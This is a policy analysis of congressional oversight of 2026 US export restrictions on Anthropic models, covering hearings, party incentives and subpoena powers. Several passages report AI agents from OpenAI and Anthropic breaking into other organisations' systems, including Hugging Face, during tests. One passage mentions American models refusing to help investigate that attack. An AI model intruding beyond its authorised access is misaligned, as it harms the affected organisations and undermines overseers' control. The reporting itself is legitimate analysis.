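Kessler told the committee that the restrictions were a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Asked whether public rules for the whole industry would follow, he said, "I think that's going to happen." Eighteen days later the White House finished its framework and kept it secret. Kessler had given no date and may have meant a later set of rules. Agencies often develop general rules from individual cases, but companies can learn from a case only if the agency explains it.

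Kessler's exchange with Ami Bera, a California Democrat, may have produced the most important thing Congress has learned so far. Bera asked whether the government had the authority to compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers had now seen that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if they stay outside the process in Trump's June order. That process is voluntary on paper, but Kessler, who heads the agency that sends the letters, linked declining it to export controls. Emil Michael made a similar threat three months later, but he doesn't run the controls, as Kessler does.

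However, the quotation mentions only the tools, and the condition attached to them is the reporter's paraphrase. A transcript would show how directly Kessler linked the tools to that condition. He also seems not to have answered Bera's question. Bera was asking about a legal duty to take part, which is different from a power that can be used against a company after it refuses.

#### The limits of a budget hearing

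Other members reasonably used their time on other matters. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise BIS's policies before paying for more enforcement. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, asked why BIS had not acted on a letter that four committee chairmen sent in October 2025 about risks in areas such as subsea cables. The chairmen had waited nine months for action, so the four members who wrote without a committee's backing had little reason to expect a quick answer.

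A budget hearing is a poor place to examine the June order, mainly because key officials do not attend. BIS does not test models, and the calls with Amodei on 12 June involved Treasury Secretary Bessent and other officials, so Kessler could truthfully refer the hardest questions to people who were not at the hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, summarized the problem well in his opening statement when he complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies. However, witnesses do not have to respond to opening statements.

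The setting had one advantage, because Kessler wanted to more than double his enforcement budget and so had a reason to be helpful. The committee would have got more from that advantage by calling him back to testify alongside someone from the testing centre.

### The senators' letter of 3 August

Two days after the White House finished the framework, five Democratic senators sent nine questions to six senior officials, including Lutnick, Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The signers were Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly. In the text from Senator Schiff's office (2026), they accept that the administration may have been responding to real dangers, but they complain that nobody can predict what it will do next and that customers will turn to Chinese models as a result.

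They offer two weak pieces of evidence for this. First, the share price of a Chinese AI laboratory on the US export blacklist roughly doubled after the June order. At most, that shows what investors expected, and share prices move for many reasons. Second, Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July, had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model because American models refused to help. This is a real drawback of strict safeguards. The senators suggest that American developers are making their models too cautious out of fear of the government, but the refusals could equally reflect the developers' own policies.

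The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The table below lists their questions alongside what has become public from other sources.

| What the senators asked | What is otherwise on the public record |
|---|---|
| By what process and standards do officials decide that a model needs restricting? | The August framework may set this out, but the White House has not published it. |
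| Which legal powers will they use, including against foreign nationals inside the United States? | Lutnick cited two provisions in June. Kessler and Michael have both said since then that export controls remain available. |
| Which agencies and officials assess the risk and make the decisions? | Under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director decides which models are covered. The order names nobody to decide on restrictions. |
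| Can independent experts take part in the testing, and under what authority? | The White House says it will share its methods with researchers who need them. |
| Can a company see the evidence, answer it and appeal? | The order provides no appeal. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence in June. |
| What are the criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting restrictions, and how do officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability? | Lutnick wrote of "appropriate safeguards" on 26 June. No definition of the term is public. |
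| What law lets officials demand changes to a model, and how do they record such demands? | An unnamed official said the June controls would end once Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's protections. No written demand is public. |
| How will officials avoid cutting off American customers, allies and foreign employees who pose no risk? | The letter of 26 June exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and of its listed partners. Britain reportedly asked for an exemption and did not get one. |
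| Could the June actions push customers towards Chinese models? | No official assessment has come to light. |

The question about demands for changes is probably the most useful. The senators asked specifically about informal demands, and about cases where officials raised the possibility of export controls if a company did not comply. An honest answer would cover pressure that never became an order, including any pressure on OpenAI, and would show whether the government keeps records of it.

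The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether any of the six officials replied. Small signs suggest that Congress as a whole had not received a full account by October. Two Democratic senators were still asking about the framework on 6 October. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief from the same month apparently written by Harris and Cho for the Congressional Research Service, still says Commerce "reportedly" imposed the June controls. Congress's analysts would hardly need that word if they could cite an official explanation. But analysts are cautious by habit, and officials could have sent a classified reply that the five signers cannot discuss.

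### Other AI hearings in 2026

Committees held repeated hearings on AI in 2026, but some covered release decisions less than their titles suggest. Michael Kratsios, whose White House office later helped with the August framework, was a relevant witness, but he testified to the House on 14 January, five months before the June decisions. His testimony was about the administration's AI Action Plan. According to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, Democrats criticised him over the administration's campaign against state AI laws.

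#### The cybersecurity subcommittee in June

The House subcommittee on cybersecurity met on 4 June, two days after Trump signed the executive order and eight days before Commerce acted against Anthropic. Its chair, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said the president was "right to act". He also promised to watch how the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) carried out its part of the order, calling this "a central oversight question" for the months ahead (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The witnesses came from Google, an industry forum, a security start-up and a civil liberties group, and none could speak for the government.

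Some of their testimony still bears on release decisions. Jack Cable, the start-up's chief executive, said that only 6 percent of the 1,500 vulnerabilities Anthropic had disclosed through Mythos had been fixed. The usual argument for giving trusted partners early access is that they can fix their software before attackers get the model. If repairs are that slow, a few weeks of early access may not protect much, which could justify either a longer delay or not relying on delay at all. Chris Meserole, who runs the industry forum, asked for clearer guidance on export controls, a request that looks prescient even though he was thinking of the rules for sharing security information between companies.

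The subcommittee scheduled another hearing for 10 December, on encryption risks and the country's readiness for a major AI incident. The House Homeland Security Committee's notice, *Not If, But When*, listed four witnesses, again all from outside government, so nobody from CISA was included.

#### Requests and hearings about hacking incidents

In August, attention moved from the government to the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and 19 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson for public hearings with the chief executives, according to MLex's *AI CEOs should testify before Congress about security risks, House Democrats say* (2026). In a separate letter to Anthropic, published by Representative Casar's office (2026), members said that Congress "must hold oversight hearings" but meant hearings into the company's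 conduct, not the executive branch's use of its powers. Either kind would have needed the Republican majority's agreement.

A letter to OpenAI on the same day contained 23 questions and set a deadline of 24 August. In one question, the members asked whether the models that the White House previews belong to the same family as those involved in the hacking, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. The answer would help show whether government testers had a chance to notice the problem before it escalated.

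Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Homeland Security subcommittee, opened his own investigation in September. He asked OpenAI for documents by 1 October, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). He held a hearing called "Rogue AI" on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that Hawley had invited Sam Altman, who declined.

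The hearing dealt mostly with whether developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. It touched on the administration's policy when Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, dismissed the White House Accord, signed the day before, as unenforceable. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, urged companies and the federal government to publish more about what frontier models can do and how well their safeguards work. Publishing this information would also help outsiders judge release decisions, since they could compare a restriction with the test results. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

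#### Export controls on chips

The Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, "Protecting America's AI Advantage: Oversight of US Export Controls", was about Nvidia, though its title could also have covered the Anthropic order. The chair, Tim Scott, and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, concentrated on chips reaching China and did not mention Anthropic in their opening statements, which are reproduced in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Warren asked why Commerce had failed to use its tools to stop the chips. *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) reports that in July she had also invoked a statutory power to demand the administration's export control records about chips.

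Members complained that Commerce used export controls too little against chip sales, while the June and August letters raised the concern that it had used them too abruptly against a model. These complaints are compatible, and a committee could combine them by asking Lutnick why his department acted against Anthropic within hours but, on Warren's account, let Nvidia's exports through for years.

Lutnick may soon face senators in any case. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee authorised a subpoena for him if he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. The day before the Nvidia hearing, *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December* (Stanciuc, 2026) described his session as a sworn, transcribed interview about Nvidia. He would be under oath, but on a different subject from the Anthropic letters he signed.

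The Nvidia inquiry also shows that Congress can uncover contradictions when it chooses to question people about the same facts. House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours, and the next day they questioned the company's top lawyer, Tim Teter, for nine and a half. Huang had told them that Teter was in charge of export compliance, but Teter said he really wasn't, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). No committee is known to have questioned Bessent and Amodei in this way, though their accounts of 12 June conflict at least as sharply.

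### The hearings on President Biden's AI order

Congress has held hearings on a president's AI powers before. President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 that, among other things, required developers of powerful models to notify the government and share their safety test results. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies in war or emergency. A Republican-led House Oversight subcommittee examined the order five weeks later and again in March 2024.

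The first hearing, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2024), was mild. The chair, Nancy Mace, noted the use of "extraordinary emergency powers" but said that nobody could yet judge the order's effects. One witness, the economist Samuel Hammond, praised the order's attention to models that could help make biological or cyber weapons, but worried mainly that it did not do enough to get the government using AI itself. Another witness, Daniel Ho of Stanford, said that the executive branch could not fully achieve the order's aims without Congress.

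In the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (March 2024), Mace made a sharper objection, calling the use of the Defense Production Act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal". She cited 20 state attorneys general who argued that the law lets the government promote production but not act as a gatekeeper for new technology. She added that emergency powers over AI would have no natural end, because AI is not going away, and that a government store of companies' test results would attract foreign spies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that the order stretched the law and urged Congress to reassert its authority. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, defended the order by reading out approving remarks that the Republicans' witnesses had made in December.

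Little followed directly from either hearing. Congress passed no law to limit this use of the Defense Production Act, and in September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. The hearings may have helped spread the argument against Biden's order, but it remained in force until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

Mace's objection largely applies to the events of June 2026. Officials again used an older law for a purpose Congress probably did not have in mind, and the effect was much greater, since Biden's order made companies report on their models while Lutnick's letter took two models off the market. However, ECRA, the law behind Lutnick's letter, at least mentions emerging technology and letters to individual companies, while the Defense Production Act, which Biden's order relied on, does not mention testing software for danger.

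All nine witnesses at the two hearings came from outside government. That worked fairly well because Biden's order was public and ran to more than 100 pages, so experts from think tanks and universities could explain where they thought it exceeded the law. Outside experts could do the same today with Lutnick's short letter and the public part of Trump's order, but hardly any of them have seen the August framework or the request to OpenAI. To examine those, a committee would have to call the officials themselves.

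## Why might Congress avoid holding these hearings?

The Center for American Progress, which called for these hearings in August, suggested that the current Congress might not hold them "for fear of upsetting the administration". In that case, it argued, the next Congress should make the subject its top priority. The Center raised this fear only as a possibility and offered no evidence about any member's motives.

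Republicans might worry that a damaging hearing would cost their party votes. Individual members might worry that Trump would back a rival in their next primary. Even if most members are willing to hold a hearing, the few committee chairs who can schedule one might not be.

If committee chairs are the obstacle, we would expect members who cannot call hearings to raise the subject in letters and at hearings on other topics, and they have. The minority does have some investigative tools, though Rapallo (2026) complains in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* that Democrats' debate about how to resist Trump has rarely been specific about these tools.

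Committee chairs also had other priorities. The House Oversight Committee's *Restoring America Through Oversight* (2025) counts 54 hearings that year and begins its account of them with an inquiry into former President Biden's health and who was really running his White House. POGO's *7 ways Congress should sharpen its oversight in 2026* (2026) found that Congress as a whole spent much of 2025 refighting disputes about the previous administration.

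Fear of a primary challenge is a weaker explanation. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June, the deadline to enter a primary had already passed in most states, and since 3 November nobody in Congress has faced a primary before 2028. If primaries were the main obstacle, Republicans should have grown bolder over the summer and bolder still after the election. They did on chips, where a Republican-led Senate committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick. But the Nvidia revelations came out at about the same time, so the timing is weak evidence that primaries had been holding Republicans back. Members also depend on the president for other things, such as campaign help and his signature on their bills.

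### Investigations under unified and divided government

Party loyalty is the best-studied of these explanations. Political scientists study it by comparing unified government, in which one party holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress, with divided government.

Early evidence suggested that divided government made little difference to how often Congress investigates. *Divided We Govern* (Mayhew 1991) counted only investigations that got at least 20 days of front-page coverage in the New York Times, and found them spread roughly evenly across unified and divided government. Kriner and Schwartz (2008) updated Mayhew's list and also measured how extensive and intense each investigation was. According to *Can Enhanced Oversight Repair “The Broken Branch”?* (Kriner 2009), they found that investigations increased dramatically under divided government, especially when the opposition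 majority was united, and were rarest when a united majority shared the president's party.

Parker and Dull (2009) studied congressional investigations from 1947 to 2004, not just the famous scandals. They measured how often investigations occurred, how many days they lasted, and how many pages the committees published. According to LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014), they found more frequent and longer investigations under divided government in the House, but not in the Senate. Congress also investigated popular presidents less.

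The evidence on the Senate is mixed. Senators serve six-year terms and can act more independently of their leaders, which might explain the difference Parker and Dull found. But *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection* finds that the Senate became much more likely to investigate under divided government after the 17th Amendment introduced direct election of senators in 1913. A Senate Judiciary Committee staffer quoted in Brookings' *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* also expected "more oversight hearings" when the opposing party is in the White House. I think the partisan pattern is well established for the House and likely, but less certain, for the Senate.

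In polarised periods like the present, members of the president's party gain little by investigating him, because they mostly agree with him and share his electoral fate. *Investigating the President* (Kriner and Schickler 2016) has the longest data series on these investigations, covering 1898 to 2014 and nearly 12,000 days of hearings, a total given in the pair's article for Good Authority. It finds that party control affects investigations most when the parties are far apart. From the late 1930s to the 1970s, when each party contained both liberals and conservatives, Congress routinely investigated presidents even under unified government. Three Democrats who disagreed with their own president about policy did so: Martin Dies and Howard Smith investigated Franklin Roosevelt's agencies, and J. William Fulbright examined Lyndon Johnson's war in Vietnam.

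These are correlations, and other things change when party control changes. Kriner tried to isolate the effect of party control by studying critical hearings on the Iraq war over 62 months. Party control predicted the number of hearings better than casualties or major events did. But control of Congress changed only once in that period, after the 2006 election, when the war was already going badly.

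This varies by committee in more recent House data. Brookings' *House oversight of the executive branch* calculated the share of each committee's hearings and letters that dealt with executive oversight in the first 18 months of two Congresses. The median committee's share fell from 36.9 percent under divided government to 24.9 percent under unified government. Each committee below oversees a part of the government involved in the June decisions or the August framework.

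| House committee | Relevant responsibility | Divided, 2019–20 | Unified, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Affairs | BIS and export controls | 32.6% | 9.7% |
| Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce's testing centre | 40.2% | 22.0% |
| Financial Services | Parts of the Treasury | 23.6% | 6.4% |
| Intelligence | The NSA | 64.9% | 33.3% |
| Oversight and Reform | The White House and agencies in general | 60.8% | 40.5% |
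| Armed Services | The Pentagon, including the NSA | 18.4% | 32.1% |
| Homeland Security | CISA | 36.9% | 43.4% |

The Foreign Affairs Committee, which has the best claim to examine Lutnick's letter, had one of the steepest proportional drops. The committees responsible for the Pentagon and CISA became more active, so unified government doesn't rule out oversight. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) find that committees also oversee agencies early in a period of unified government, often to steer those agencies in a new direction.

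Committees run by both parties have scored poorly on oversight when their own party held the presidency, so the lack of hearings in 2026 needn't mean that Republicans are unusually timid. The Lugar Center, which grades committees on their oversight hearings, gave nine House committees an A for 2019–20, when Democrats ran the House and Trump was president. Seven committees in the Republican Senate failed. After Democrats won the presidency and both chambers, 19 of 34 committees failed in the first half of 2021, according to the Lugar Center's *New Congressional Report Card*. In *Oversight Democrats Get an “F” in Oversight* (2021), House Oversight Republicans complained that the Democrats' oversight "stops during a Democrat administration".

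Members loyal to the president have a practical reason to avoid investigations. The article *Investigating the President* (Kriner and Schickler, 2014) analysed 3,507 hearings into alleged executive misconduct between 1953 and 2006 and found that more days of such hearings lowered the president's approval rating. Another 9,761 hearings that oversaw the executive branch without alleging misconduct had no measurable effect. A Republican chair could probably have held a calm hearing on how Commerce tests AI models without hurting Trump. Party loyalty is therefore a good explanation for the lack of accusatory hearings, but only a partial one for the lack of routine hearings.

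### Fire alarms and silent companies

Congress may have been waiting for complaints. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz 1984) distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, members check on agencies routinely, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that help citizens and companies notice bad decisions and complain, and they step in when someone does. Members usually prefer fire alarms because patrols take time and mostly find nothing wrong. On this view, few hearings can be a sign that the system is working.

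Fire-alarm oversight depends on someone raising the alarm and a legislator responding. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that scholars know much less about the response than about the alarm, and that earlier scholars assumed aggrieved groups would always complain.

Congress normally hears of complaints through public notice, comment periods and lawsuits, which ECRA largely rules out. Anthropic's case was unusually visible, and four House members wrote to Lutnick within a week of the company's complaint in June. Omni's *Anthropicbråk blåser liv i kongressens AI-debatt*, a Swedish summary, reports that members of both parties told Politico nobody had informed them of the Anthropic decision in advance.

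Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. A frontier developer needs officials' goodwill for its next launch, government contracts, and access to the agencies that test its models. Complaining puts all three at risk, while competitors share any benefit from clearer rules. Anthropic's public thanks to the administration in June may have been sincere, but a company that feared retaliation would probably have said much the same. Congress therefore cannot treat companies' silence as evidence that there are no problems.

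Businesses that lost access have less to fear, but they know less about what happened. Legion LegalTech could describe how the order affected its Canadian developers, but not why Lutnick signed it.

An executive who testifies voluntarily may look disloyal. A subpoena could help by letting him tell officials that he had no choice, so some companies might welcome one.

### Incentives peculiar to AI

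#### China

Members of both parties worry about appearing to help China catch up. A committee chair who questions a security restriction may seem careless about Chinese hackers, and one who proposes stricter rules may face David Sacks's warning about losing the AI race. A chair can avoid both criticisms by not holding hearings.

The argument about competition with China can also support hearings. At a House roundtable in April, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the AI Policy Network, warned that the country could lose its edge if Congress did not act on key security concerns, according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). The senators who wrote in August argued that sudden shutdowns push customers towards Chinese models. A chair who wanted to look tough on China could therefore easily justify a hearing, so I doubt this worry alone kept anyone from holding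 one.

#### Campaign money

AI companies and investors committed large sums to the 2026 campaign. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules. These are early sums, not campaign totals. Federal Election Commission filings would show each side's final spending and whether it helped or opposed members of the relevant committees.

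This money may not discourage hearings on executive control. Donors who dislike regulation may be glad to hear officials explain why they took a product off the market, but they may not want their own executives to testify about their promises to the White House. I expect the money to influence which witnesses a committee calls and what any later bill says more than whether the committee holds a hearing.

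#### Limited expertise

Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and few members have a technical background. After a briefing on AI models with their safeguards removed, Republican Andy Ogles said that Congress was "light years behind", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Democrat Maxwell Frost said at the April roundtable that he had no faith in Congress to put sensible safeguards in place.

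Members who fear looking foolish on a technical subject have some reason to avoid hearings. But most of the open questions about the events of June concern who made a decision, when, and under which law, and any competent lawyer can ask them. Members would need technical help mainly to judge how dangerous the jailbreak was, and they could hire a few outside experts for that.

#### Divided jurisdiction

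No single committee oversees everyone involved. When Kessler told the Foreign Affairs Committee that analysing the models was another agency's job, he was referring to a testing centre that the Science Committee supervises. Each chair can reasonably think the subject belongs to somebody else but can also resent a colleague who takes it up.

The Nvidia inquiry has already produced a dispute over which committees take part. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that his committee was left out of the private interviews with Nvidia's executives and blamed its chairman's decision. Himes thought his committee's regular intelligence briefings made it uniquely able to ask how chips had reached China. A similar dispute over the Anthropic order would be worse,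 since it would involve more agencies.

#### Secrets and private briefings

Kriner and Schickler argue that members investigate partly because it brings them publicity. Classified evidence removes much of that reward. A member could spend weeks learning how the NSA tested a model and then be unable to mention the result in a speech.

Congress might avoid public hearings because members can learn about AI more comfortably in private briefings. In the spring, OpenAI and Anthropic gave classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, and OpenAI said it had held several others with congressional committees in the same week. The committee's Republican chair, Andrew Garbarino, also hosted private roundtables with AI executives and told Axios that such meetings help make sure "Congress is asking the right questions". That is a fair defence, because members who understand a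 model will question officials better. But a chair who already feels well informed has less reason to hold a public hearing, and the public can't judge questions asked in private.

### Innocent explanations

The June dispute ended quickly. House committees normally give a week's notice of a hearing. With that notice, a chair who decided on Monday 15 June to examine the Anthropic order could have held a hearing on 22 June at the earliest, four days before Lutnick began easing the controls. By early July both models were back, the only known lawsuit was over, and the company had stopped complaining. Members may have concluded that their time was better spent on unresolved problems.

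This explains why Congress held no hearing in June, but it is a weaker explanation from August onwards, because the secret framework was a continuing problem.

Congress was also short of time, with an August recess followed by an election campaign. Speaker Mike Johnson had already cancelled 35 voting days in 2025, about a quarter of the total, according to House Rules Committee Democrats (2025), a partisan source. Committees can meet on days without votes, but members who have gone home rarely attend. However, committees held hearings on BIS's budget, rogue AI agents and Nvidia, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. It probably led committees to choose subjects that were more urgent or attracted more attention.

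Officials may also have been unwilling to testify. Raw Story's *‘Made some lame excuse’* relayed a Washington Post report that senior officials were avoiding congressional requests to testify in 2025. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had held only two full hearings with administration witnesses that year. A committee chair who expects officials to refuse must either proceed without them or fight a president of his own party over subpoenas.

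I think the most convincing explanation is that many members agreed with the policy. Ogles, who had praised Trump's June order, told his subcommittee that the most advanced models could find and exploit unknown flaws "at machine speed", according to Hendrix's transcript. A member who believes this may see a brief shutdown as prudent, even if Commerce's legal reasoning was weak. Many Democrats share the concern, including the five senators who wrote in August.

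Agreement with executive control is a poor reason to skip a hearing. A member who wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous model has a strong reason to find out whether it used that power competently the first time. But members who avoid hearings out of agreement rather than fear may change their minds if someone shows them that the process worked badly.

### Republicans who challenged the administration

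Over the past two years, Republicans do not seem to have been too frightened to oppose Trump on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a freeze on state AI laws from his tax bill, although Lutnick had backed the freeze. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block some chip exports, and his committee approved it even though Sacks had criticised it. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Republicans joined Democrats in November in criticising the administration's handling of chip exports, after the reports about Nvidia and China. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, publicly demanded answers about Nvidia's chief executive.

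Mast's committee oversees BIS, and he was willing to resist the administration over chips, yet the committee is not known to have called a hearing on Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The administration seemed too lenient towards China on chips but, if anything, too strict on Anthropic's models, so Republicans who want tough export controls had a policy reason to object only on chips. This matches Good Authority's historical examples, in which chairs investigated a president of their own party when they disagreed with him.

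But fear could produce a similar pattern. A nervous Republican would pick a safe issue on which to disagree with the president, and one of the safest is taking a tougher line on China than he does. Defending Anthropic, which officials had accused of recklessness and which had fought the Pentagon in court, would have been riskier. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin took some of this risk when they signed the June letter, but they didn't have to attack Trump, because the letter contained questions and no accusations.

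Todd Young, a Republican senator, responded to the Anthropic decision by warning that AI's risks could be catastrophic and that the country should not just trust private companies to make the right choices, according to Omni. A Republican could say this openly without conflicting with the White House. Young's response suggests that part of the party saw the events of June mainly as evidence that Congress should regulate companies.

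To show that fear was decisive, someone would need evidence that a chair wanted a hearing but dropped it for fear of the White House. Committee staff would know whether anyone drafted a hearing notice and canceled it after the administration called. Without such evidence, party loyalty and agreement with the policy explain most of what happened, though fear may have discouraged a few members.

### The new majorities' incentives

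Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, so party loyalty will favour hearings instead of discouraging them. Voters also seem to want more scrutiny. Lopes and Totten report in *‘Put the oxygen mask on first’* that seven in ten respondents to the AP Voter Poll said Congress was not doing enough to check presidential power. The research suggests that investigations of Trump will increase sharply, at least in the House, but they may not cover AI releases.

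Even when the opposing party controls the House, most hearings are not about oversight of the executive branch. Reynolds and Gode (2021), in *Divided Government, Disruptive President*, counted every House hearing in 2019 and 2020, when Democrats last held the House under Trump, and found that only 22 percent concerned such oversight. Committees relied much more on letters, 63 percent of which were for oversight, but fewer than 4 percent of those oversight letters concerned technology or transport. Hearings also started slowly, and committees generally spent more of their time on oversight from May 2019 onwards. New chairs have to hire staff and request documents first, so if Democrats win the House in 2026, few hearings in spring 2027 would not mean that they had lost interest.

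#### Competing priorities

House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries has set up five working groups for the first 100 days, on healthcare, housing, groceries, energy and caregiving. Robert Garcia, who is expected to chair the Oversight Committee, is preparing investigations into the Trump family's businesses, immigration enforcement, corporate wrongdoing and the Epstein files. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026), based on conversations with committee staff, adds Elon Musk and the war in Iran to that list. David Hopkins, a political scientist at Boston College, told Lopes and Totten that Democrats are in a stronger position the more they talk about affordability, health and social security.

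More than half of respondents to an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. But a voter who is angry that a data centre is raising her electricity bill may not care who received GPT-5.6 first. A committee that wants to respond to her has more relevant topics for a hearing than how Commerce interprets "deemed export".

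Corruption is a more natural starting point for members. If officials chose trusted partners as a favour to friends or donors, members could include release decisions in investigations they already plan. But they might look only for corruption and, if they found none in the partner lists, lose interest without asking whether the June order was lawful or the technical evidence was sound.

#### Democrats who want more testing

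Many Democrats think the government should test frontier models more thoroughly. Some, like Josh Gottheimer, want mandatory reviews before release, which would give officials more formal power than they have now. A hearing that showed the current reviewers to be careless or vindictive might make such a bill harder to pass, since the bill would give power to the same administration. The hearing could also help the bill by showing that officials already have this power in practice and that it needs rules. Members promoting a bill will probably prefer witnesses who support that conclusion.

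Members of Congress may also prefer to question companies. According to the Associated Press, Elizabeth Warren concluded that Nvidia's chief executive "cannot be trusted" and that Congress has a duty to pass laws. King & Spalding's *Where do we go from here* predicted that Democratic investigators would soon turn to the private sector if the administration withheld information. Questioning companies could be useful, since OpenAI and Anthropic have their own copies of their messages with officials. But officials could face less scrutiny if the hearings became mainly about whether companies are safe.

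#### Turf and publicity

Rivalry between committees will continue after the election. Jeffries declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI, which could question all the agencies involved, but Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. These leaders now have more to protect than they did in the minority.

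In the research on approval ratings, only hearings alleging misconduct lowered presidents' ratings. A majority that wants to weaken Trump therefore gains more from accusing Lutnick of retaliation than from reconstructing what CAISI tested before 12 June, though the reconstruction would do more to show whether the accusation is true. More hearings would not necessarily mean better ones. Brookings' *Investigations done right and wrong* describes Paul Light's study of 100 major government investigations from 1945 to 2012, in which other factors predicted quality and impact better than divided government did.

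Republican members could improve the hearings if they took part seriously. They will have reasons to defend Trump while he is in office, but they also know that a later Democratic president could send the same kind of letter to a company they like. A chair who wanted their help could start with that possibility and invite Obernolte and Franklin to ask the questions that Lutnick may never have answered.

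## How can committees obtain the evidence, and how can the executive branch resist?

Lutnick could legally ignore the four House members who wrote to him in June. The committee chairs who take over in January 2027 will, in principle, be able to compel answers. The White House spent much of November 2026 preparing to resist their demands, and one of its measures applies to private companies that hold copies of the records Congress would want.

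### The committees' powers

A committee normally starts with a letter asking for documents and telling the recipient to preserve them. The executive branch treats a letter from a chair differently from one from an ordinary member. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which interprets the law for the rest of the government, thinks officials owe a response only to people using authority delegated by the full House or Senate. In practice, that mostly means committees.

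If letters don't produce enough evidence, committee lawyers can hold a transcribed interview. They question a witness in private, often for most of a day, while a stenographer records every word. The witness attends voluntarily and usually takes no oath. This format would suit questions about the disputed phone calls of 12 June.

Witnesses in a deposition testify under oath, and a committee can compel them to attend. House rules have generally kept agency lawyers out of depositions. In 2019 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that officials may disregard a subpoena for a deposition that excludes agency lawyers, so the two sides can spend months disputing who may attend.

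A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Most House chairs can issue one alone, while Senate chairs usually need a committee vote or the consent of the senior minority member.

When someone defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to hold that person in contempt. House Democrats should have the votes. The Irish Times' *Democrats signal plan to investigate corruption claims against Trump administration* gave them 258 of 435 seats with four races uncalled, so they could lose 40 of their own members and still have a majority. Enforcing the vote is harder:

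- **Criminal contempt.** The chamber refers the case to the US attorney in Washington, who works for the attorney general. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former Trump advisers, went to jail this way, but under President Biden. Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026) considers the present Justice Department unlikely to prosecute, though a later one would have up to five years to do so. Trump has also promised pre-emptive pardons for staff and allies whom he thinks Congress will target unfairly, as Caputo (2026), in *White House requires signoff before staffers testify to Congress*, reported.
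- **A civil lawsuit.** The chamber asks a judge to order compliance. This doesn't depend on the Justice Department, but it is slow.
- **Inherent contempt.** The chamber sends its own sergeant-at-arms to arrest the witness. IBTimes UK's *White House Blocks Federal Employees From Answering Subpoenas* notes that a pardon would not necessarily prevent this. Neither chamber has done it since the 1930s, and it is hard to imagine the sergeant-at-arms arresting a cabinet secretary who has federal bodyguards.

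Congress can also attach conditions to money. In December 2025 it withheld a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. It could likewise withhold money from Commerce until Lutnick produces the file on the Anthropic order, but the president would have to sign that law or Congress would have to override his veto. BIS has also asked for more enforcement money, and Congress can refuse the increase without the president's approval.

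### The legislative-purpose test

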